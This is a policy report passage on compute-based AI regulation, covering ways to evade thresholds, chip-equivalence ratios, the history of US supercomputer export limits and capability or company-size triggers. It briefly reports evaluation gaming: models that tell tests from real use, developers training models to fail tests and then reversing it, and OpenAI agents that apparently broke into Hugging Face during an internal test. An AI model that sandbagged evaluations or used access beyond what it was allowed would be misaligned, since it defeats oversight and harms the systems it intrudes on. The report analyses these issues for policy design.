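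MIRI's 2025 draft of an international agreement on superintelligence sets a far lower limit. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor, and nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, so an undeclared cluster of that size would need five years to reach the training cap. A 10^26-operation run in 90 days would take more than 2,000 such clusters working together.

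The low limit makes evasion much harder, but its practicality depends far more on chip prices than a higher limit's would. Sixteen H100s cost about $420,000 in 2025, and GB300s with the same total speed cost about $180,000. If prices fall for three more years at the rate Epoch AI estimates, that speed would cost about $55,000, which many university departments and small firms could afford. Inspectors would then have to monitor a huge number of ordinary users or leave some unmonitored.

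### Training over several sites

Developers normally keep a training run in one place because the chips exchange results after every step, and a step may last only seconds. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full update in 16-bit numbers is 144 gigabytes, which takes nearly 20 minutes to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. Newer methods compress the updates and let each site train on its own for many steps before the sites average their changes.

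The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The chips spent about 96% of their time computing when they were all in the United States, and 83% when they were spread over three continents. In March 2026, another group released Covenant-72B, which volunteers had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It was the largest run of this kind its developers knew of, and it took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the European threshold.

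At 83% of normal speed, the 10^26 run would need about 39,000 H100s instead of 32,500. The real number is probably higher, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and some of the work is wasted. This tends to get worse as the number of sites grows. Nobody has publicly shown that 2,000 small clusters can train one large model efficiently, so distributed training is a weak threat to MIRI's limit for now.

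Splitting a cluster between sites is a much stronger threat to a high limit, like the one in the executive order, than to a low one. A company with 150,000 H100s could put half of them in each of two buildings and keep both under the limit. Large companies also have private fibre between their sites, which is much faster than the public internet. Google trained Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, across several data centres in 2023.

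One option is to count all the computing a developer uses, wherever the chips are. The US export rule of November 2026 does part of this by combining data centres linked closely enough to work as one, but the methods behind Covenant-72B don't need close links. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and alert the regulator when the total reaches a set share of a threshold. The companies wouldn't have to see the customer's code, but they would have to share records with each other, because a customer could otherwise avoid an alert by renting a little from each. Limiting the speed of links between chips is another option, but it would also affect ordinary scientific computing, and Ansari found no analysis of what speed would prevent AI training while still allowing scientific work.

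### Adding up different chips

A developer can easily calculate a training total for a mixture of chips by counting the operations on each kind and adding them up, but a cluster limit needs a common unit for the different chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a system for checking whether AI companies have slowed their research. Each company would convert its chip-hours to a unit such as the H100-equivalent and publish the conversion ratios every two weeks. They think extensive auditing could keep the total error to about 6%.

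The choice of ratio can cause a much larger error. The table shows how many H100s one chip counts as on three measures.

| Chip | By peak 16-bit speed | By peak 8-bit speed | By memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | – | 1.0 |

Nvidia's and AMD's newest chips score nearly the same on every measure. The H20 counts for eight times as much if the regulator measures memory speed instead of peak computing speed. Intel's Gaudi 3 is as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so its speed relative to the reference chip halves if the regulator compares 8-bit speeds instead of 16-bit ones.

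These ratios also leave out utilisation. A cluster with 10,000 each of the H100, the MI355X and the Ascend 910C equals about 43,000 H100s by peak 16-bit speed. If the H100s run at 40% utilisation and the others at 30%, the cluster does the work of only 35,000 H100s, so the peak-speed figure is nearly a quarter too high.

Measured speed would be fairer to second-tier vendors, but it is a bad basis for a legal limit. It changes with every software update, and an owner could run a deliberately slow test to stay under the limit. Peak speed is public and hard to fake. Using it will overestimate how fast some second-tier chips are in practice, but for a safety rule that is better than underestimating.

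### Control at the factory

Regulators may not need to deal with each vendor separately, because most vendors depend on the same few suppliers. TSMC makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory outside China, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC could record the serial number and buyer of every AI chip, or refuse to make designs that lack a required control. Either measure would cover a new vendor's cheap chips from its first order.

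This is the best answer to the coverage problem, but it works only for future chips, and only if the factory knows who its real customers are. TSMC did not know it was making dies for Huawei when Huawei ordered them through other companies.

Chinese factories are outside the system, but their share of the world's computing power is still small. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers of the GB300 alone got about 18 times as much computing power as Huawei could produce at most in that whole year. Controls at TSMC and the memory makers would therefore cover most new chips, and Chinese production does little to weaken them as a way of tracking who has computing power.

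Controls built into chips already can't stop everyone from crossing a threshold if they don't cover Chinese chips. Huawei's 2025 output was enough for several training runs of 10^26 operations and dozens of 10^25. An agreement to cap training would need China to impose the same controls on its own factories.

The United States is trying to keep that output low instead. The MATCH Act, attached to the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and give allied governments 150 days to bring in matching controls. Negotiators softened the part on maintenance, so ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, according to Faisal, so Chinese factories are still adding equipment. Ansari warns that by the time secure usage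 records are developed and built into most chips, chipmaking may not stay this concentrated for much longer.

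## Can a threshold be adjusted on a schedule as computing changes?

Lawmakers can schedule changes to a compute threshold, but they first have to decide what the schedule should hold constant. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have to rise about sevenfold in five years to keep the cost of a training run at the limit the same, but fall to less than a hundredth of its present level to keep the capability of a model at the limit the same. The most complete precedent is a US limit on the speed of exported computers, which officials raised seven times between 1994 and 2002 as ordinary computers reached it.

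### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

Until 2006, US export rules rated computers in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). *Computers* (1994), from the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security), sets out the calculation. An exporter worked out how fast each processor could do arithmetic, adjusted the figure for the length of the numbers, and combined the results for all the processors in the machine. Like TPP today, the rating was calculated from the design, so exporters didn't have to run a test.

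*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limit's history for Congress. The table combines its dates with those in the official rules and audits.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Months since last change | What the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | – | Definition of a supercomputer |
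| January 1996 | 7,000 | 23 | Civilian buyers in 50 countries, including China, Russia and India |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 42 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 7 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 4 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 | All buyers in those countries |

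Military buyers had lower limits until August 2000, starting at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the whole change in *Export Controls* (2002) as a nearly thousandfold increase. That figure compares the old definition of a supercomputer with the later licence limit for countries such as China. But exporters already needed a licence in 1994 to send China anything above 260 MTOPS, so the limit for Chinese buyers rose about 730-fold. By either measure, the limit more than doubled each year on average.

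### Overtaken by ordinary machines

In 1997, a Commerce Department official told Congress that many, if not most, personal computers were already faster than 195 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration conceded in the same testimony that advances in technology had "soon overtaken" the 1994 limits. By then, single chips could reach 1,300 MTOPS, and the official expected that a limit of 2,000 MTOPS might cover video game machines within a year or two.

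The department wanted its policy on limits to stay effective for 18 to 24 months, according to one of its reports, *High Performance Computers*. But none of the limits officials set between July 1999 and January 2001 lasted more than a year.

Officials used forecasts to try to get ahead of the market. GAO testified in 2000 that the government had relaxed controls based on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, rather than on actual sales. The limit of 28,000 MTOPS, for example, was just above the rating of an eight-processor computer that the industry expected to sell widely in early 2001.

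The last increase shows how this could go wrong. An industry group wrote to the Commerce Department in August 2001 to ask for a higher limit. In his report to Congress, the president then justified a limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the report and found that only Unisys was making such a server and that some of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials said they lacked the resources to assess availability themselves.

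The limit had little to do with danger. Defense Department officials told GAO that the figure of 190,000 was based on the market and on what the government thought it could control. Computers at or below that speed could do 98% of the department's own military computing. The adjustments kept the government's ability to enforce the limit roughly constant, but each increase raised the military value of the computers that didn't need a license.

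### Clusters of cheap computers

Buyers could also get past the limit by linking ordinary machines. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), people had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president announced in August 2000. GAO pictured one such cluster at a research centre in India, a country for which exporters needed licences. GAO called the control system ineffective because it applied to each machine separately.

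GAO listed raising the limit to match the clusters as one remedy, but agencies disagreed about how useful a cluster was. The State Department argued that clustering had made the controls unenforceable. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not do what a single fast machine could. Officials at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. GAO pointed out in 2002 that the new limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build.

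The same question applies to cheap AI chips, because a cluster's peak speed overstates the performance its owner gets. But the Defense Department's argument is weaker today. All large AI training runs use clusters, and the software for running them is widely available, so a buyer who links many permitted chips loses less performance than a buyer did in 2001.

### Waiting for the rules

Legal requirements added to the delays. A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase in a report to Congress, covering the availability of the affected computers from other countries, every military use of them, and the effect on national security. Congress also had six months at first to consider some of the changes, and by 2006 the wait was 60 days. *High Performance Computers* (2002), another Commerce Department report, notes that the changes of August 2000 did not take full effect until the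 next fiscal year because of this waiting period.

The reporting requirement slowed officials down but did not make them do the analysis. GAO found that the president's 2000 and 2001 reports did not meet the law's requirements. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reached the same conclusion about the next report.

International agreement took longer still. The United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, stayed at 28,000. The group agreed to the higher figure that December. The United States put the agreement into its regulations a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

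### A new measure in 2006

By then the measure was out of date. MTOPS ratings depended mostly on how fast a processor's clock ran and left out memory and the connections between processors. A 1995 Stanford University study had judged MTOPS a poor basis for export controls, but the government didn't replace the measure until April 2006.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT):

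adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 WT, so a computer with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. The bureau wanted to separate the specialised machines it considered most dangerous from clusters of ordinary ones. MTOPS had also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors had become good at, and this could double a computer's rating. The bureau chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters were already on the Top 500, a public list of the world's fastest computers.

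Later increases lagged behind the market. The limit rose from 8 to 12.5 WT in September 2016, nine months after the Wassenaar members agreed to the change, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The increase from 29 to 70 WT took 15 months, from December 2021 to March 2023. The Bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) gives the reason that servers with 32 processors were about to pass the old limit, much as in 2002. The members expected the new limit to be enough for "a few years' growth".

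The limit rose from 0.75 WT in 2006 to 70 WT in 2023, or about 31% a year, at almost the same pace before and after 2016. Price-performance grew at a similar long-run rate of 33% a year. A simple formula could have produced nearly the same limits without negotiations or waiting.

But a formula would not have kept the limit useful for AI, because the measure counts only 64-bit arithmetic and AI chips mostly use 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. When the government decided to restrict AI chips in 2022, it had to introduce a new measure, TPP.

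### Four indexes

Lawmakers could index a compute threshold to at least four things. The table starts from 10^26 operations and applies each index for five years. The hardware and algorithm rates are those used earlier for prices and algorithmic progress, and inflation is assumed to be 3%.

| Index | Change each year | Threshold after five years | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | × 1.49 | 7.3 × 10^26 | Cost of a run at the threshold |
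| Algorithmic progress | ÷ 2.8 | 5.5 × 10^23 | Capability of a model at the threshold |
| Largest known run | × 4.6 | 2.1 × 10^29 | Distance from the frontier |
| Inflation | × 1.03 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Nothing that matters for a count of operations |

The first two results come from these sums:

10^26 × 1.49^5 ≈ 7.3 × 10^26

10^26 ÷ 2^(60/8) = 10^26 ÷ 181 ≈ 5.5 × 10^23

The second sum uses 60 months and a halving every eight months, which gives seven and a half halvings.

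After five years the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,300. A threshold that rises with price-performance would still cover only runs that cost $140 million or more at the baseline rental price, and would miss many models more capable than any the original threshold was meant to cover. A threshold that falls with algorithmic progress would cover every model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today. But it would fall to 5.5 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $770,000 at the baseline price and would cost around $105,000 after five more years of cheaper hardware, so universities and small companies would have to write transparency reports.

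Applying both indexes at once gives a threshold of about 4 × 10^24, which holds neither cost nor capability constant. No technical method can settle how to weigh cost against capability, because that is a choice between sparing small developers and examining capable models.

Some of the indexes are also harder to measure than others. With the older hardware trend of 33% a year, the price-performance index gives a threshold of 4.2 × 10^26 after five years, a little over half the figure in the table. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. At 1.6-fold a year, the rate for small models in the NanoGPT contest, the threshold would fall to about 9.5 × 10^24. At tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, it would fall to 10^21. These two results differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand, which is too much uncertainty for a formula in a statute.

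Limits set in dollars can be indexed to inflation, which is easy to measure. California's $500 million revenue limit is not indexed. At 3% inflation, it will be worth about $431 million in today's money after five years, so the law will slowly extend to smaller companies. Indexing the limit would be simple and would require no forecasts about AI.

### A share of the largest run

A relative threshold covers models trained with more than a set share of the compute used for the largest run so far. If the leading models now take about 10^27 operations, as Sacks said, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would be 10^26, the same as the threshold in the American laws.

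Setting the threshold as a share of the largest training run would give the regulator a steady workload. Kumar and Manning forecast that, in the median case, 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028. The total number of models above fixed thresholds, by contrast, keeps rising. A regulator could choose a different workload by changing the share. The median forecast is six to eight models a year within a factor of about three of the largest run, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about thirty.

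The simulated count stays steady largely because the simulation fixes the mix of model sizes relative to the largest run, which leaves little room for the number near the top to change. The actual counts varied more. From 2020 to 2023, the numbers of models within a factor of ten of the largest run were 7, 19, 16 and 11. When Kumar and Manning ran their simulation on those years, the medians were 12, 9, 9 and 9. All the actual counts fell inside the simulation's 90% intervals, but in 2021 and 2022 a regulator who had planned for the median would have had about twice as many models as expected.

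The main weakness is that developers can't know in advance whether the rule will cover them, because that depends on competitors' secret plans. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run to date, which used 10^27 operations, and a company plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations for next year. If nobody trains a bigger model in the meantime, the company is covered. If a rival trains one with 4.6 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 4.6 × 10^26 and the company is exempt.

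Kumar and Manning describe a version that reduces this problem. The regulator would look up the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period and apply that figure to every model trained during the period. Many companies would still plan a run under one threshold and finish it under another, because a run of 10^26 operations can take 90 days or more and companies reserve chips long before that. They couldn't count on the threshold rising enough to exempt them, but the uncertainty would mostly be in their favour. As long as the largest run doesn't shrink, the threshold won't fall, and a run that is below it today will stay below it.

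A regulator would also need to know how large the largest run was. In 2000, experts similarly proposed requiring an export licence for any computer fast enough to rank on the Top 500 list. GAO reports that supporters liked the list because it used a public test that anyone could repeat. No comparable test exists for AI training. Many developers keep their compute totals secret, and McCandlish's statement about Claude suggests that outsiders' estimates are often too high. Overestimating the largest run would raise the threshold for everybody.

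Even with perfect information, a relative threshold would stop covering some models that are no safer than before. If training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and the threshold rises with it, a model at the threshold in 2026 would be at less than a twentieth of the 2028 threshold. Kumar and Manning say the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Relative position matters less for abilities that stay dangerous even when they become familiar, such as help with biological weapons.

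The growth can't continue for long either. After five years of falling prices, a run at the table's figure of 2.1 × 10^29 operations would still cost about $39 billion. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, the largest run would use ten times that many operations.

### Delegated acts in the EU

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a rule it writes under powers the legislature has given it. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The procedure could therefore be faster than the Wassenaar group's once the Commission decides on a change.

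The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. By the calculations above, these would move it in opposite directions, and Kumar and Manning note that the EU can move it either way. The phrase "state of the art" fits a threshold that rises with the leading models, and so does the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. But raising the number of operations would help the threshold track the most advanced models only if they used more operations than the rest.

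Raising the threshold to 10^26 would greatly reduce the Commission's workload. In the median forecast, 77 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026, and only 24 will exceed 10^26. But the higher threshold would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026. The Commission would have to designate those models one by one to cover them.

The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026, more than two years after the Act came into force. It is unclear whether the Commission has started to draft a delegated act.

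### California's annual review

Under California's SB 53 (Business and Professions Code section 22757.14), the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update three of the law's definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to companies with ample resources. The review therefore covers both the threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue threshold of $500 million.

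The department has to consider:

- Thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must align with a definition adopted in federal law or regulation as far as that is consistent with the purposes of the state law.
- The views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies.
- Whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, the earlier the better.
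- How simple it is to work out who is covered.
- Whether outsiders can verify it.

The last three criteria favour a fixed number. A relative threshold does badly on all three because developers would have to wait for a figure based on a rival's secret total. But the review is meant to keep the law aimed at the frontier, which is a relative goal. The obvious compromise is a fixed number that the legislature revises from time to time, as in California.

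The purpose doesn't clearly indicate whether the threshold should rise or fall this year. It should rise if leading models use 10^27 operations, because a model at 10^26 is then well behind them. It should fall if some Claude models below 10^26 also advanced the frontier, because it then already misses frontier models. Both conditions can be true at once, and then no number of operations would match the purpose well. Congress has also passed no definition that the department could align with.

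The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments on June 1, 2026. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, still showed no report in August.

The department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to pass as a bill. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If compute needs keep halving every eight months, they will have fallen by a factor of 2.8 between the report and the new law. California's threshold would also differ for a while from those of New York and Illinois, which now use the same one, unless they changed theirs at the same time. In 2002, the United States similarly had a limit for computers that was almost seven times that of its partners.

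### Formula or judgement?

The history of MTOPS thresholds gives good reasons to use a formula. Officials with discretion adjusted the threshold too late in the 1990s and too early in 2002. They relied on forecasts from companies that wanted to sell computers, and they repeatedly failed to give Congress the analysis the law required. A formula would at least make legislators decide openly what they want to hold constant, and it would let companies know next year's threshold in advance.

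Yet a formula written in 1994 would have failed too. The bureau's rule of thumb was that chips doubled in capability every 18 months. Applied to the 1,500 MTOPS of February 1994, that rule gives about 60,000 by early 2002, less than a third of the limit officials chose. The formula would have followed single processors while the market moved to multiprocessor servers and clusters. It would also have kept adjusting MTOPS ratings for years after experts had stopped trusting them.

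Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, suggested basing the limit on actual sales instead of an assumed growth rate. Every six months, officials would have identified the processors that had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of their speed. Experts told GAO that the sales data might be unreliable, and one official objected that such a limit would be unrelated to national security. That official's objection also applies to any AI model threshold tied to a price index.

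The choice of price data can determine whether a threshold rises or falls. A threshold indexed to the purchase price of computation would have risen in 2025, when that price was falling. One indexed to H100 rents would have fallen in 2026. Rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to November, so keeping the rental cost of a run constant would have meant lowering the threshold from 10^26 to about 6.3 × 10^25 operations. Companies just under the old limit would have come under new duties because a shortage of memory chips had raised rents.

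A wrong adjustment can also do more harm in one direction than in the other. All the pressure on the MTOPS limit was to raise it, and officials could leave the worst cases to other controls, such as a ban on sales for weapons programmes. With AI models, a threshold that rises automatically would exempt increasingly capable models each year without anyone having to decide that this was safe. An automatic cut would extend the rules to small developers who may have no lawyers and no warning.

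For the number of operations, letting an agency use its judgement by a set deadline looks better than a formula. A law could require the agency to publish a decision every year, with its reasons, and to give developers notice before a lower threshold takes effect. The EU's Commission can act quickly but has no deadline, while California's department has a fixed date but cannot make the change itself. Giving one agency both the power and a deadline would avoid the worst delays of the MTOPS years. The agency would still need enough staff and data to do its own analysis, which the Commerce Department said it lacked in 2002.

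## Should capability tests or company size replace compute as the trigger?

Neither capability tests nor company size should replace compute entirely. A trigger based on company size covers large developers' efficient models, which compute thresholds increasingly miss, but it exempts small firms. Capability tests could identify a small firm's dangerous model, but only after the firm has trained it. They also require every developer to test its models just to learn whether the law applies.

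### A dangerous model for $5 million

Suppose a start-up with $2 million in revenue spends $5 million on AMD's MI355X chips at July's rent of $4.71 an hour. That pays for about 1.06 million chip-hours. At 30% utilisation, the chips perform:

1.06 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 2,500 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

This is less than a third of the European threshold and about a thirty-fifth of the American one. If compute needs halve every eight months, the start-up could match a model that took 10^26 operations about three and a half years earlier. Even if its model could give expert-level help with making a biological weapon, the start-up would have no duties under any of the three state laws, and in Europe the model would not be presumed to pose a systemic risk.

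The start-up could get further by retraining a model that someone else has released for free. California's SB 53 counts the original training run toward a model's compute. But according to the text in AGORA, a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Under that wording, a start-up could spend $3 million improving an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and still have no duties. Casper and colleagues also recommend leaving openly available resources out of a developer's total, so their stricter accounting would not cover this start-up either.

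### Testing for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do a particular harmful thing. In a cyber test, an AI agent might try to break into a copy of a vulnerable network. In a biology test, the model might answer questions about failed laboratory procedures, or novices might attempt a task with and without its help. A law could attach duties to any model that scores above a set level. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would not weaken such a trigger, because it doesn't depend on how the developer produced the ability.

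A composite score measures general ability instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, using the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues applied to 38 of them. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows a curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a × (C − D) is 2, it should score 88%. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if their scores come from different benchmarks.

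*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests using an index of this kind to slow AI development. The government would require AI companies to reserve perhaps 70% of their compute for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. It would adjust those minimums according to how capable the models had become. Auditors could test unreleased models inside the companies, which is practical for a handful of large developers.

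A general index works poorly in the start-up's case. A model trained heavily on biology could be dangerous in that field and still get a low overall score because it is bad at mathematics and programming. A biology test is more likely to catch it, but a regulator who relies on such tests has to think of each danger in advance and write a test for it.

A legal capability trigger also gives developers a reason to want low scores. They normally want high ones, and the private benchmarks that Lifland and colleagues recommend keep them from training on the answers. But keeping the questions secret would do little to stop a developer from training its model to fail questions about viruses, then undoing that training after the test. Some models may also score low without being trained to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models have become better at telling tests from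 real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

Capability tests can be wrong even when developers run them honestly. OpenAI's o1 did far better on science questions than GPT-4o after a small amount of extra training, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Someone who downloads an open model can also add tools or training that the developer never tested.

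Screening every model would produce many false alarms. Suppose a regulator has developers test 1,000 models a year, of which five are dangerous. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it flags four dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones, and misses one dangerous model. The regulator then has to evaluate about 54 models in full. If each screening test costs $20,000, developers pay $20 million in total, nearly all of it to test harmless models.

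Capability test results also come late. A thief could steal the start-up's model during training, before any test has shown that it needs protection. With a compute threshold, a developer knows its duties before it starts training, which is one of the criteria in California's annual review.

Lifland and colleagues avoid capability tests in one of their proposals. To limit how far companies automate AI research, they would let companies use only models that finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine. A model's training date is much easier to check than its abilities. Their ideal is a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors, but they warn that risk assessments are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could more easily misuse such a rule.

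### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. The trigger could be a company's yearly spending on AI research. A company above the limit would have duties however little compute its latest model took. This would solve the problem that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations and so fall below a compute threshold set at that level.

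Caputo (2025) explains that compute used to identify the leading companies because only large companies could pay for the biggest pre-training runs. A rule about those runs therefore put the burden on the companies best able to bear it. As developers get more of their improvements from other methods, the size of a pre-training run becomes a less reliable guide to which companies are leading. Regulators can look for those companies directly by using a spending test.

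Many safety duties also make more sense for a company than for a model. A company has to protect its models from theft, control what AI agents do inside the company and let employees report dangers at all times, including before it releases anything. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a duty that began at release could have come too late.

Cheaper chips affect a test of total research spending less than they affect a limit for a single training run. A developer that can train last year's model for half the price usually spends the savings on a bigger model or more experiments, so its budget doesn't fall. A company that spends $1.5 billion a year would have to cut its budget by a third to drop below a limit of $1 billion.

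The start-up's $5 million is a two-hundredth of that limit, and lowering the limit enough to include it would also bring in thousands of ordinary software companies. Cheaper chips and better algorithms worsen this weakness by letting a company train a dangerous model while it is still small. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore works best if dangerous abilities appear first at large companies and regulators use the time before those abilities spread to prepare. California's legislature accepted a similar risk when it passed SB 53.

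State laws use revenue instead of research spending. According to a July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, legislators added the revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. A company with a model above 10^26 operations but less than $500 million in revenue must publish a transparency report that gives its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The report does not have to include any assessment of catastrophic risk. Even if the start-up had used 35 times as much compute, its report could have left out the model's ability to help make a weapon.

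Revenue is easier to verify than research spending, since companies already report it for tax. Research spending is a better measure of the size of a new laboratory that has raised billions and sold nothing, but regulators would have to decide which salaries and chips count as research. Casper and colleagues warn that developers can shrink their reported costs if the rules leave out discarded versions and repeated work. A test based on the whole research budget reduces this problem because that budget already includes failed experiments.

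Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The bill has no compute threshold, so it would cover a large company's cheap models. But the $5 million threshold weakens as chips get cheaper. If each dollar buys 49% more computation a year, $5 million will pay for about 9.5 × 10^24 operations on the start-up's chips after three years, up from 2.9 × 10^24 now.

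### Requiring both tests or either one

Lawmakers can combine triggers by requiring a developer to meet all of them, which narrows a law, or any one of them, which widens it. Most recent proposals require all of them. Anthropic's framework, for example, covers a developer only if it has trained a model above 10^25 operations and has large AI revenue or research spending. This covers large developers whose models are between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but not the start-up, which meets neither condition.

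A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines a capability test with measures of company size. These measures include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending or revenue, more than 500 AI employees, and a training run above 10^26 operations. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, a company would also need to control an AI system above a capability threshold set by a new state commission. Because this requirement is added to the size test, it can only exempt companies, and the start-up, which meets none of the measures of size, would not be covered however capable its model was.

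A more promising approach, which Heim and Koessler support, is to use compute to decide who has to run tests, and the results to decide who has further duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, also treats compute as a first filter to combine with other measures, and expresses scepticism about general thresholds based on company size. It sorts thresholds into four groups, based on the developer, the cost of training, the model and the model's effect on the world.

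The filter would have to be much lower than today's thresholds to catch the start-up. At 10^24 operations, it would cover any training run that costs more than about $1.4 million at the baseline rent, or about $420,000 after three years of prices falling at Epoch AI's rate. The filter would then include many small companies and some university laboratories, but they could manage this if the only automatic duty was a short test that the government provided. Better algorithms would still weaken the filter. If compute needs keep falling 2.8-fold a year, the start-up could train an equally capable model with 10^24 operations after about a year.

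The EU already allows either of two routes, the presumption above 10^25 operations or designation by the Commission. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with American bills, which often rely on high compute thresholds together with cost or revenue. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what it has to consider:

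- The number of parameters and the amount and quality of training data.
- Training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, time or energy that training took.
- What the model takes in and produces, including unusual types of data such as biological sequences.
- Results of benchmarks and evaluations, how easily the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use.
- Its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access.
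- The number of registered end users.

Benchmark results and biological data could both support designating the start-up's model, and neither depends on chip prices. But the Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the start-up's model is about three and a half years behind them. It could therefore be difficult to designate even if it can help make a weapon, especially if it has few users.

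The Commission also has to learn that the model exists. It generally treats models that can produce text, images or video as general-purpose AI once their training compute exceeds 10^23 operations, so the start-up has basic duties in Europe, such as keeping technical documentation. Officials can ask for that documentation if they become suspicious. But if the start-up has already published the model's parameters, a designation can't remove the copies.

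The table compares the start-up with a large company that earns $2 billion from AI, spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and has never trained a model with more than 5 × 10^25 operations. Both companies' models have the same dangerous ability.

| Trigger | Start-up, 2.9 × 10^24 | Large company, 5 × 10^25 | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Before training |
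| More than 10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered | Before training |
| More than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Not covered | Covered | Before training |
| Michigan's bill | Not covered | Covered | Usually before training |
| Anthropic's framework | Not covered | Covered | Before training |
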